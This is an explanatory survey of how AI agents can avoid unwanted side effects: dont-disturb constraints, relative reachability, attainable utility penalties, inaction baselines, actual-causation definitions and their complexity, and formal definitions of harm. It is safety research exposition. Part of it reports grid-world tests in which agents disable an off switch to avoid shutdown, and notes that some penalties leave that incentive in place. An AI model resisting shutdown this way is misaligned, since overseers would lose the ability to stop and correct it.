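Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed a way to keep a planning program from doing damage while it follows orders. In one of their examples, a user tells a program to bring disk usage below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable files. Their remedy is a constraint written dont-disturb(C), where C is a condition such as "the file exists or has a copy on tape". If the condition holds for a file at the start, it must still hold for that file after every step of the plan. A weaker constraint, restore(C), requires only that the condition hold again at the end of the plan, unless the user's goal rules this out. Under restore, a program may unpack compressed files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards.

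These constraints don't require the agent to repair anything. If the condition is that a colleague's files are private, and one of them is already public, the agent may leave it public. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, since an agent that changes nothing satisfies all of them. For ordinary constraints, which require a condition to be true whatever the initial state, no general procedure can determine whether a set is consistent.

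Checking an act takes little computation. The planner tests each effect of the act against the constraint, which takes time proportional to *e* × *c* for *e* effects and a constraint with *c* elementary conditions. Checking an act with 5 effects against a constraint with 20 conditions takes about 100 steps. If the planner finds a conflict, it can still accept the act if the effect was already present at the start. Otherwise it can avoid the circumstances in which the effect occurs, take a precaution such as backing up a file, or look for another act. Weld and Etzioni preferred such constraints to a utility function because, in the worst case, an agent looking for the best plan has to examine every plan.

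Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent is the only cause of change. In such a world, the initial state and the state after inaction are the same, so it makes no difference which one the outcome is compared with. The trolley problem violates this assumption. If the constraint protects all six people, neither option satisfies it, because somebody who was alive at the start dies either way. Weld and Etzioni also considered extending the constraints so that an agent would stop people from harming themselves. They expected users to find this extremely annoying and warned that the agent might spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent instead of doing useful work.

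Lindner and colleagues define a do-no-harm principle that checks whether each harmful fact in the final state would still be there if the agent had skipped some of its acts. Suppose a crate blocks a wheelchair ramp, and a delivery robot moves the crate aside, drives up the ramp, and puts the crate back. Weld and Etzioni's rule permits this because the ramp was blocked at the start, but Lindner and colleagues' principle forbids it because the ramp would now be clear if the robot had skipped the last step. Conversely, Lindner and colleagues allow an agent to cause a harm that it later repairs, whereas dont-disturb forbids even a temporary violation. In the trolley model, their principle forbids pulling the lever but permits doing nothing, since a bystander who does nothing has no act to skip.

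### What counts as doing nothing

In the trolley model, doing nothing is an "empty action" without conditions or effects. The trolley still keeps moving, so the machine has to predict the result of doing nothing, just as it does for any act.

Inaction is harder to define when the agent is already in the middle of something. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If at any moment the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so any act that avoids the crash looks harmless by comparison. The agent can spill coffee in the car without penalty, because a crash would have spilled it too. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is hard to define such a default that works for every task.

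A designer can also define inaction as never having switched the machine on. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does this with a separate table of probabilities for how the world develops without the agent. This baseline can differ from one in which the agent is present but idle. If the delivery robot stays at the depot, the courier sets out late and Ana gets a cold lunch. If the restaurant had never had a robot, it might have sent the courier straight away, and her lunch would have been hot. A robot that brings a lukewarm lunch has therefore helped her compared with an idle robot, but harmed her compared with no robot. A world without the robot may also be harder to predict, since people would have made other arrangements long ago.

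Designers of software agents can sometimes choose a harmless substitute for each act and use it as the baseline. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with insuring such agents, pairs sending an email with saving a draft, and executing a trade with simulating one. A contract fixes the pairs in advance so that an operator can't wait to learn the price of an act and then pick the baseline that makes the act look least consequential.

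### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tested several baselines in simulations. Their starting point is a reward that leaves something out. If a designer rewards a robot only for crossing a room quickly, the robot may walk through a vase. A machine with a complete welfare function would not have this problem, because the loss of the vase would lower the value of the outcome. A side-effect penalty is a substitute for designers who can't list everything that matters. In the scheme of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives at each step

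r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

where *r* is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds that the robot would save by breaking the vase, but not the reward for an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

One simple way to define deviation is unreachability, which measures how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*, which is 1 if the agent is already in *y*, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if getting there takes time or might fail. The unreachability of the baseline state *s′* from the current state *s* is 1 − R(s; s′). It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after the agent has broken one vase, this measure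 gives it no reason to spare the others.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore introduced relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over all states *x* in the set of possible states S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

If a robot can break any of several vases but can't mend them, and we ignore the time it needs to get around, breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is 0.75 after two broken vases and about 0.999 after ten. Each broken vase adds less than the one before, and the eleventh adds only about 0.0005. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which would require information about what people value.

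Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward that the agent could expect if it took act *a* in state *s* and then did its best for that goal, with later rewards counting for less. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent receives

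R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing now. An act that reduces one of them to 4 changes the total by 6 out of 20, or 0.3. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses about 0.2 in reward. The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designer really wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, reasoning that an act that wrecks the agent's surroundings will interfere with most goals.

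Both measures respond to losses or to absolute changes rather than to simple differences, so the baseline no longer cancels.

### How each baseline fails

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small grid worlds. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline, adapted from Turner and colleagues, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest act. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour, and 0 the undesired behaviour.

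With the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalised even for changes it didn't cause. One grid world is a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a certain square, which takes equally long whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8. With relative reachability or attainable utility measured from the starting state, its score fell to 0, because it removed the dish to prevent an irreversible event, the customer eating it. Unreachability didn't have this effect, but only because the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty was always 1 and didn't affect its choice.

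With the inaction baseline, the agent can gain by undoing its own good effects. In another grid world, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With several of the penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, scoring 0, while an agent without a penalty scored 0.98. The problem did not occur with the version of relative reachability that leaves out the time needed to reach a state and counts only losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so that version does not penalize it.

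The stepwise inaction baseline avoided both failures, since the agent is penalized only once for each change. These scores are averages over 20 repetitions, and Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that worked best for each combination. The zeros are strong evidence, because no β they tried did better on average. The high scores are weaker evidence, because a designer who doesn't know what the reward leaves out can't tune β this way.

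Penalizing each effect only once has a drawback when the agent should clean up after itself. If the delivery robot opens a park gate, the open gate becomes part of the baseline at the next step, and the robot has no incentive to close it. If the penalty covers every change, the robot is penalized again for closing it. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, the robot would have a reason to close the gate. The same mechanism also returns the vase to the belt, and only a judgement about which state is better can separate the two cases.

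The stepwise baseline also misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, its destruction is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing further, one following its latest act and the other as if it had skipped that act. They compare the two at all later steps, giving less weight to more distant ones.

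Turner and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison can matter in a test in which the agent will be shut down unless it disables an off switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns one point per step, and each later point counts 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference, 1. If the simulated agent instead keeps doing nothing, it is shut down, and the penalty becomes substantial.

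The experiments used five grid worlds. The agent could push a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, bump into a person, disable the off switch, return a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. "Yes" in the table means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no | yes | yes |
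| Attainable utility, starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, inaction | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, without simulated futures | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The same, with simulated futures but counting only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

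Counting only losses fails in the off-switch test because an agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would lose by doing nothing, which counts as a gain. Penalizing gains as well solves this, but Krakovna and colleagues note that it can also discourage desirable changes. The two groups report different results for the starting-state baseline in this test. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents with that baseline left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Those agents learned by trial and error, whereas Turner and colleagues' agents with that baseline planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

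### What the penalties cost to compute

For the starting-state baseline, the agent stores one state and simulates nothing extra. For the inaction baseline, it needs one simulation of the world without its acts, or many if chance plays a part, which it can extend one step at a time and reuse for every option. For the stepwise baseline with delayed effects, it has to start new simulations at every decision. The planning agents of Turner and colleagues had five possible acts and looked up to nine steps ahead, so the penalty alone took up to 45 simulated steps per decision. This count grows in proportion to the number of acts and the length of the simulation, so the computation is tractable if the agent has a good model, such as the perfect one Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents.

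The measure of deviation can take much more computation. Relative reachability requires computing how reachable each state is from every other. A world with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, and so about 1.1 × 10¹² pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is intractable beyond grid worlds and suggest using a sample of representative states. Attainable utility preservation needs one table of values per auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues used 30 goals and found that five were enough in the crate test. With 30 goals and five acts, the tables for the same million states have about 157 million entries. They still double in size with each additional variable, so larger worlds require approximate values. The penalties' definitions make this computation necessary, since a machine that can evaluate outcomes directly doesn't need to know which states it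 could still reach.

### Work since 2025

The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for agents that estimate the effects of an act before carrying it out. Comparing outcomes with the starting state can penalize an agent for changes it didn't cause, while the stepwise baseline ensures that an agent receives no penalty for doing nothing. The paper's penalty averages only the negative changes across several value functions. Turner and colleagues found that counting only losses leaves an agent with an incentive to avoid shutdown.

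According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied unrequested changes by language-model agents when evaluating the agents, rather than when training them. One evaluation method, ToolEmu, replaces the agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that the agent can do no actual damage. The paper tests a training method that adds examples of tool calls the agent should not make. In its experiments, this method did no better than ordinary training on the good examples alone.

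Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using a baseline, which is the expected value of the world's future if nobody deploys the agent. They count anything below this baseline as detrimental. They observe that theoretical results about AI systems often measure how far a system falls short of the best possible performance, which doesn't show whether the system does any good. In the delivery example, the park route is worth 7, which is 1 less than the pavement route but 4 more than staying at the depot.

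A threshold of this kind doesn't distinguish a broken vase from a disaster, so Marklund and colleagues add a lower reference point, the "orthogonal value". This is the expected value of a future unrelated to human preferences, for example one in which the world is in a random state at every step. The severity of a bad outcome depends on how far it lies from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a robot that lowers the value to 99.9 by breaking a vase has gone a thousandth of the way. They didn't use the worst possible outcome as the reference point because only a capable and malicious agent would bring it about, and they are concerned with agents that do damage while pursuing something else.

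## Deciding which effects an act caused

A machine can rank its options correctly and still be wrong about what an act did. Suppose that in the trolley model a hitman shoots the person on the side track just before the bystander pulls the lever. That person is dead whatever the bystander does, so pulling the lever has a value of 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing has a value of −5 − 1 = −6. The machine correctly recommends pulling the lever. But if it attributes every difference between the initial and final states to the bystander, it also attributes the death the hitman caused to him.

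*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) uses a case like this to criticize earlier programs. Some of these programs compare the initial state with the final one. Others include the death in the description of the act, so that pulling a lever kills someone in the same sense as shooting him. Both shortcuts work in thought experiments with one agent and two options, but the first goes wrong when other agents act at the same time.

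### Whether a consequentialist needs causation

Gustafsson (2019), in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, gives two common accounts of an act's outcome: the whole possible world that would be actual if the agent performed the act, or the total future state of that world. Neither account mentions causes. On either account, Jupiter's orbit is part of every act's outcome but, like Ben's wait behind the parked van, has no bearing on the choice.

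The word "consequences" suggests something narrower. According to Erik Carlson's *Consequentialism Characterized* (1995), Lars Bergström looked for an interpretation that was acceptable in ethics and close to the word's ordinary, causal usage. Carlson notes that "outcome" doesn't seem to have the same causal connotations. Gustafsson reports that Carlson also argued that a causal interpretation is plausible for a consequentialist only if it values acts the same way as one of the two accounts above.

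Suppose Billy is about to throw a rock at a bottle, and he never misses. Suzy can throw too, and her rock would get there first. Losing the bottle is worth −10, and Suzy's enjoyment of throwing is worth 1. If she throws, the outcome is worth −9. If she doesn't, Billy breaks the bottle and the outcome is worth −10. But if only the effects of her own act count, throwing is worth −9 and refraining is worth 0, so she should refrain, even though this makes the world worse by 1. Someone may still think Suzy shouldn't break other people's bottles, but that view is about what she does, not how good the world will be.

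Leaving out causation still leaves difficulties about what would have happened. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, points out that the agent performs only one of the options, so its actual consequences must be compared with merely hypothetical ones. In an example from Gustafsson, a selfish person will become an investment banker and do little good, which is worth 1. Volunteering would be worth 2, but he would volunteer only if he were less selfish. If he were less selfish, becoming a banker would be worth 3, because he would use his riches well. The comparison therefore implies that whichever option he takes, he should have taken the other.

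A machine with a fixed causal model avoids this result. When comparing acts, it changes the act and leaves everything earlier as it was, so the banker is always selfish and banking is always worth 1. Gustafsson rejects this solution for people, because a person who chose against all his beliefs and desires would not be in a coherent state of mind.

A consequentialist machine that only has to choose can therefore do without causal attribution, but other tasks, such as judging past acts, require it. In *Good and bad actions*, Norcross (1997) argues that, strictly speaking, a consequentialist can't judge an act to be better or worse than an act performed at another time or by another person. A ranking covers the options that one agent has in one situation. Suppose a delivery robot, a parked van and a slow lift all get in Ben's way, and he misses his bus. Ranking the robot's options shows whether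 it chose well, but not whether it made Ben miss the bus.

A machine also has to attribute effects to causes if it follows a principle about causing harm. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, forbids an act if one of its bad effects is a means to a good one. To apply it, the machine has to know which effect led to which. It needs the same knowledge to apply Kant's rule against treating people merely as means.

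Learning from outcomes only sometimes requires working out what caused them. After thousands of deliveries, a robot can compare the average results of two routes without explaining any particular delay. After a single serious accident, there is no average to use, so the robot's designers have to find the decision that led to it. Programmers have the same problem when they look for the piece of code that makes a program violate its specification. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2017) mention finding such code as a practical use of formal definitions of causation in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*.

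### The but-for test

The usual formal tool is a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how they depend on one another. Some variables, such as the weather, get their values from outside the model, and these values together are called the context. If no variable influences itself, directly or through others, the context determines all the remaining values, and a machine can compute them by evaluating the equations in causal order.

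To apply the but-for test, the machine keeps the context, replaces the equation for the act with a different act, and recomputes the values. If the effect disappears, the act caused it. This takes one extra rollout for each alternative act.

The second run must have the same context as the first. If Ben was on the pavement by chance, he has to be there again, or the machine would be comparing two different days. The machine can reuse the context if it recorded it, but otherwise it must infer the context from what it observed, and inferring hidden facts is NP-hard in general.

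The but-for test gives wrong answers when an effect has a backup cause. Suppose that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. By the test, neither of them caused it to shatter, since either rock would have shattered it without the other. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In other cases of overdetermination, two causes act together although either would have been enough, as when lightning and a dropped match start a forest fire at the same time.

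Sarmiento and colleagues describe a village that draws its drinking water from a river. Its treatment plant can't cope once pollution reaches a certain threshold. A factory that makes loudspeakers discharges enough waste water to reach the threshold, and a few hours later a factory that makes medicines does the same. In a second version, both factories discharge at the same time. The village loses its water in both versions, but under the but-for test neither factory caused the loss, because the other's discharge would have been enough. Two machines that each used this test to apply a rule against causing such losses could both start production.

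### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that handles backups by applying the but-for test under special conditions. They updated it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In the 2015 version, the machine may hold some variables at the values they actually had while it changes the act. Let X be one or more variables with the actual values *x*, and let φ be the effect. Then X = *x* is an actual cause of φ in a given context if it meets three conditions:

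1. X = *x* and φ both actually happened.
2. There are a set of variables W, with actual values *w*, and other values *x′* for X such that φ would not have happened if X had been *x′* while W stayed at *w*. In symbols, [X ← *x′*, W ← *w*] ¬φ.
3. X is minimal, which means that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

When W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test. The third condition removes irrelevant additions. If dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would also meet the second condition, but the third excludes the sneeze.

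In the rock case, the model needs five yes-or-no variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, whether Suzy's rock hits, whether Billy's rock hits, and whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits it.

| Run | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy hits | Billy hits | Bottle shatters |
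|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, "Billy hits" held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first condition holds for both children, because both threw and the bottle shattered. Suzy's throw fails the plain but-for test in the second row, because the bottle shatters even without her throw. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so the machine may hold the variable for his hit at 0. The bottle then survives in the third row, which meets the second condition. Suzy's throw is a single variable with no smaller part to test, so it is a cause.

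If Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still hits the bottle and shatters it, whichever other variables the machine holds at their actual values, so his throw isn't a cause. The two throws together meet the second condition, since the bottle stays intact without them. They fail the third because Suzy's throw meets the second condition by itself.

### How the verdict depends on the variables

The result depends on including the two variables for whether each rock hits. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, it can't represent whose rock arrived first. Then neither throw is a cause by itself, and the two together are a joint cause. Halpern calls each throw "part of a cause". The same holds for the forest fire when either the lightning or the match would have been enough to start it.

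The designer can change that verdict by adding detail. Suppose the model has separate variables for a fire started by lightning alone, by the match alone, and by both. The machine can hold the first two at 0. If it then removes the lightning, the third also becomes 0 and there is no fire. The lightning is therefore now a full cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because including such variables shows that the user cares how the fire started. But two engineers with accurate models of the same fire can therefore reach different verdicts, and more computation won't settle which is right.

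The definition also gives some answers that few people accept. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, which he wouldn't have done without the antidote, and the victim survives. If the machine holds the poisoning fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. But the bodyguard only neutralized a danger that his own act had created. To avoid this result, Halpern rules out comparisons with situations less normal than what actually happened, such as one in which the assassin acts against his own plan. The designer then has to rank situations by normality as well as supply a model. Halpern hopes only to show that his definition is useful and doesn't claim to have proved any definition right.

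### Why the search is hard

Checking the second condition for a given set W takes one rollout. Finding the set is harder, because with 20 variables besides the possible cause, there are 2²⁰ possible sets, or about a million.

Halpern proves that no method avoids this in general, unless P and NP are the same. A simple device illustrates the idea of the proof. A master switch is off. Each of *n* relays copies the switch, so they are all off too. A lamp lights exactly when the switch is on and the relays meet some complicated condition, so the lamp is dark. Did the switch being off cause the lamp to be dark?

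To test whether the switch is a cause, the machine turns it on. All the relays then come on except those the machine holds at their actual value, off. It can produce any combination of on and off relays by choosing which to hold, so the switch is a cause if and only if some combination meets the condition. Deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete, whereas the but-for test on the same device takes a single rollout.

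This makes it easier to show that the robot caused a delay than to show that it did not. An accuser can name the variables to hold fixed, and a court could check the claim with one rollout. The robot's defenders may have to rule out every set of variables that could be held fixed.

The earlier versions of the definition make the search larger. They allow the machine to give W values it did not actually have, for example by setting it so that Billy never threw. This alone would make Billy's throw a cause too, since the machine could also set W so that Suzy never threw. Halpern and Pearl therefore required the effect to still occur when the possible cause has its actual value and W has its new values, no matter which of the remaining variables are returned to their actual values.

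The 2005 version corrects a mistake in the 2001 version. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of death, because it allows a test in which B shoots and C doesn't. The 2005 version also requires the effect to still occur when only some of the variables in W take their new values. If only C's behaviour changes, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's loading isn't a cause.

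The three versions have different complexities. Some of the results use the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains the yes-or-no problems that would be in NP if the machine had an oracle, an imagined device that answers any NP question in one step. A typical example is deciding whether some choice passes all of exponentially many tests. A problem in Dᵖ combines an NP question with a co-NP question, and its answer is "yes" only if both answers are. A problem in D₂ᵖ combines two questions in the same way, one from Σ₂ᵖ and one that would be in Σ₂ᵖ if its "yes" and "no" answers were swapped. The last column of the table gives the number of rollouts an exhaustive search takes to test one possible cause when there are 20 other yes-or-no variables.

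| Version | Single cause, yes-or-no variables | Single cause, any variables | Cause of any size, any variables | Rollouts by exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | about 7 billion |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | D₂ᵖ-complete | about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2015 | NP-complete | NP-complete | Dᵖ-complete | about 1 million |

Eiter and Lukasiewicz analyzed the 2001 version in *Complexity Results for Structure-Based Causality* (2002). Under that version, a cause is always a single variable, so the third condition needs no checking. They also showed that with yes-or-no variables, the machine can skip the tests that return other variables to their actual values. It then needs only one test per candidate, which lowers the problem's complexity to NP.

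Neither simplification applies to the 2005 version. Halpern (2008) showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that a cause can then consist of several variables, none of which is a cause by itself. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues worked out that the machine still has to test all the selections from W when the variables are yes-or-no, so restricting the model to such variables no longer helps. With 20 other variables there are 3²⁰ candidates, since each variable is either outside W or in it with one of two values, and each candidate can require 2²⁰ tests.

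In the 2015 version, W keeps its actual values. If the possible cause also keeps its actual value, the effect occurs automatically, so there is nothing further to test. Only joint causes require more than the search for W, because the machine must also show that no smaller part of the cause would do. A joint cause of ten events has 1,022 smaller combinations, each requiring its own search. Halpern's proof for single causes uses only yes-or-no variables, so limiting the variables to that type makes the 2015 version no easier.

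### When the search is small

Most variables in a large model are irrelevant to whether a given act caused a given effect. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, show how to remove them. The machine keeps only the variables on the paths from the act to the effect and any others that directly influence them. Finding these takes as little computation as tracing which variables a person's welfare depends on.

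The 2015 version allows a further reduction. Holding a variable at its actual value makes a difference only if the variable would otherwise change, which requires it to be downstream of the act. The machine therefore needs to consider only variables between the act and the effect. The number of sets to try doubles with each of these variables, but doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the model. In the rock case, Suzy's throw has two such variables, which leaves four sets. If 20 variables lie between the robot's choice of route and Ben's missed bus, the machine needs about a million rollouts, even if the model also describes a million other people.

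For the 2001 version, Eiter and Lukasiewicz also found a case that takes only polynomial time. Each variable must have few possible values and few direct influences, and the relevant part of the diagram must be a tree, in which only one path leads from each variable to the effect. The machine works backwards along the path from the effect to the act. At each variable, it records which sets of values could determine whether the effect occurs. A yes-or-no variable has four sets of values. If two yes-or-no variables off the path also influence each step, they have four combinations of values between them, so the machine examines at most 4 × 4 = 16 combinations per step, or 1,600 for a path of 100 steps.

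In such a tree, the 2015 version reduces to the but-for test for single causes. Variables off the path don't depend on the act, so holding them fixed changes nothing, and holding a variable on the path fixed blocks the act's influence. But pre-emption doesn't fit a tree. In the rock case, there are two paths because Suzy's hit affects the bottle directly and by stopping Billy's rock from hitting it. Eiter and Lukasiewicz extend their method to layered diagrams, which can include several paths.

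Real cases may often have a structure that makes causes easier to compute. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues cite causal models of complex legal cases in which each variable affects only a small part of the model, so a program can analyse the parts separately. They still expect that computing causes will be difficult for practical problems.

### Programs that find causes

Sarmiento and colleagues wrote their method as an answer-set program, which is a set of logical rules. A solver finds the combinations of facts that satisfy the rules. The program is part of a framework that combines a description of acts and events, a test of causation, and a set of ethical principles. It assumes that time is discrete and outcomes are certain, but allows several events to happen at once.

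Sarmiento and colleagues base their definition of causation on the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts an event as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the effect. When both factories pollute the lake at once, each discharge was sufficient by itself, so both are causes. In a simple model of the same case, the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition makes each discharge only part of a cause. When the loudspeaker factory discharges first, Sarmiento and colleagues' definition identifies its production as the cause. Their proofs of soundness and completeness guarantee that the program finds exactly the causes that fit their definition, but not that it finds them quickly.

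Other programs translate the 2015 version into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, which searches for a combination of values that makes the formula true. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) checked causes in models with more than 4,000 yes-or-no variables in under five seconds. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) treated the task as an optimization problem and checked causes in models with more than 8,000 variables within seconds. Finding a cause when nobody had proposed one took minutes. The models tested were far easier than the worst case, and both methods cover only yes-or-no variables in models without loops.

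A program can also give up exactness. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) presents approximate algorithms with adjustable precision. To illustrate how much computation approximation can save, suppose a program tries only sets W with at most three members. With 100 variables between the act and the effect, this reduces the number of sets from about 10³⁰ to 166,751. But the program can then miss causes. If four friends stand ready to throw after Suzy, each in case the earlier rocks miss, the program has to hold all four of their hits at 0 to identify her throw as a cause, so a search limited to three variables would miss it.

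### Definitions of harm

A principle against causing harm needs both a test of causation and a standard for judging situations, because causing someone's situation harms them only if the situation is bad by that standard. Two formal definitions of harm from 2022 use different standards.

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual Harm*, compare the act with a default act, such as giving no treatment. Let *y* be the actual outcome and *y′* an outcome that the default act might have had in the same circumstances. The harm is the expected shortfall:

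harm = Σ P(*y′* | what happened) · max(0, U(*y′*) − U(*y*)), summed over the possible *y′*

The maximum keeps gains from offsetting losses. Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the act's expected utility minus the default's.

The paper's main example is a disease from which half of all patients recover without treatment. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so a machine that maximizes expected recoveries ranks them equally. But half of the patients who die from the second treatment would have recovered without it. If a recovery is worth 1, the second treatment has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, while the first has an expected benefit of 0.3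 and no harm. A machine that gives any extra weight to harm ranks the first higher.

Computing this takes two rollouts per sample instead of one, with the same context in both. The model also needs information that a clinical trial can't provide. In a trial of the second treatment, 50% of patients would recover without it and 80% with it. Given only these figures, the harm could be anywhere from 0, if all who die would have died anyway, to 0.2, if all of them would have recovered. The value of 0.1 depends on the assumption that the allergy is unrelated to the patient's chance of recovering without treatment.

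*A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, defines harm using a default utility instead of a default act. An act harms someone if three conditions hold: the outcome is worth less to that person than the default utility; the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one; and that alternative would not have left the person worse off. "Caused" means actual causation, as Halpern defines it.

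The two definitions give different results for Suzy. Under the simple comparison of Richens and colleagues, with not throwing as the default, she does no harm because the owner would have lost the bottle anyway. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, with the default utility set to the value of having the bottle, she harms the owner because her throw is an actual cause of the loss.

A definition of harm based on a default act and one based on a default utility can also disagree about inaction. In the delivery example, if the robot stays at the depot, Ana gets a cold lunch worth 3, although the robot could have brought her a hot one worth 10. If staying is the default act, it can't harm her. But if the designer sets the default utility at 5 because Ana paid for a warm lunch, staying harms her, and with a default of 0 it doesn't. The designer has to justify the choice of default under either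 definition, because it doesn't follow from the causal model.

The definitions also differ in how much computation they need. Comparing an act with a default act takes two rollouts per sample, however complicated the model is. Beckers and colleagues' definition includes a search for variables to hold fixed, so deciding whether an act harmed someone is NP-hard even when the machine knows the whole context. In the lamp example, if someone needed the light, deciding whether the master switch harmed them is as hard as deciding whether any combination of relays would have lit the lamp.

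## Dividing one effect among several acts

A test of causation identifies which acts caused an effect, but it does not divide the effect among them. An obvious measure of each act's share is the difference it made, meaning the value of the outcome minus the value it would have had without that act. These differences need not add up to the whole effect. When the loudspeaker and medicine factories pollute the village's river at once, and either discharge alone would have ruined the water, each factory makes a difference of zero, so none of the loss is assigned. If it took both discharges to ruin the water, each factory would make the whole difference, and the sum would be twice the loss.

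### Shares of a rescue

Parfit (1984) discusses such cases in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" of *Reasons and Persons*. The first mistake is the share-of-the-total view, which credits each person who helps produce a benefit with an equal share of it. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform. Five people are available, but one of them, Eva, could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. On the share-of-the-total view, Eva would save twenty lives by joining the other four, so she joins them and the ten people die needlessly.

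A defender of the view can subtract from Eva's share whatever she takes from the others' shares. By joining, she reduces four shares from 25 to 20, so her contribution is 20 − 4 × 5 = 0, and she should go elsewhere. But in a second case, only Eva and three others are available, and Eva could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the hundred is 25, so on the revised view she should go elsewhere, and the hundred miners die. To avoid this, the defender must also add what she gives to the others' shares. Without her, the other three would save nobody, so her contribution is 25 + 3 × 25 = 100.

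| Rescue | Eva's equal share if she joins | Lives she could save alone | Total saved if she joins | Total saved if she goes elsewhere |
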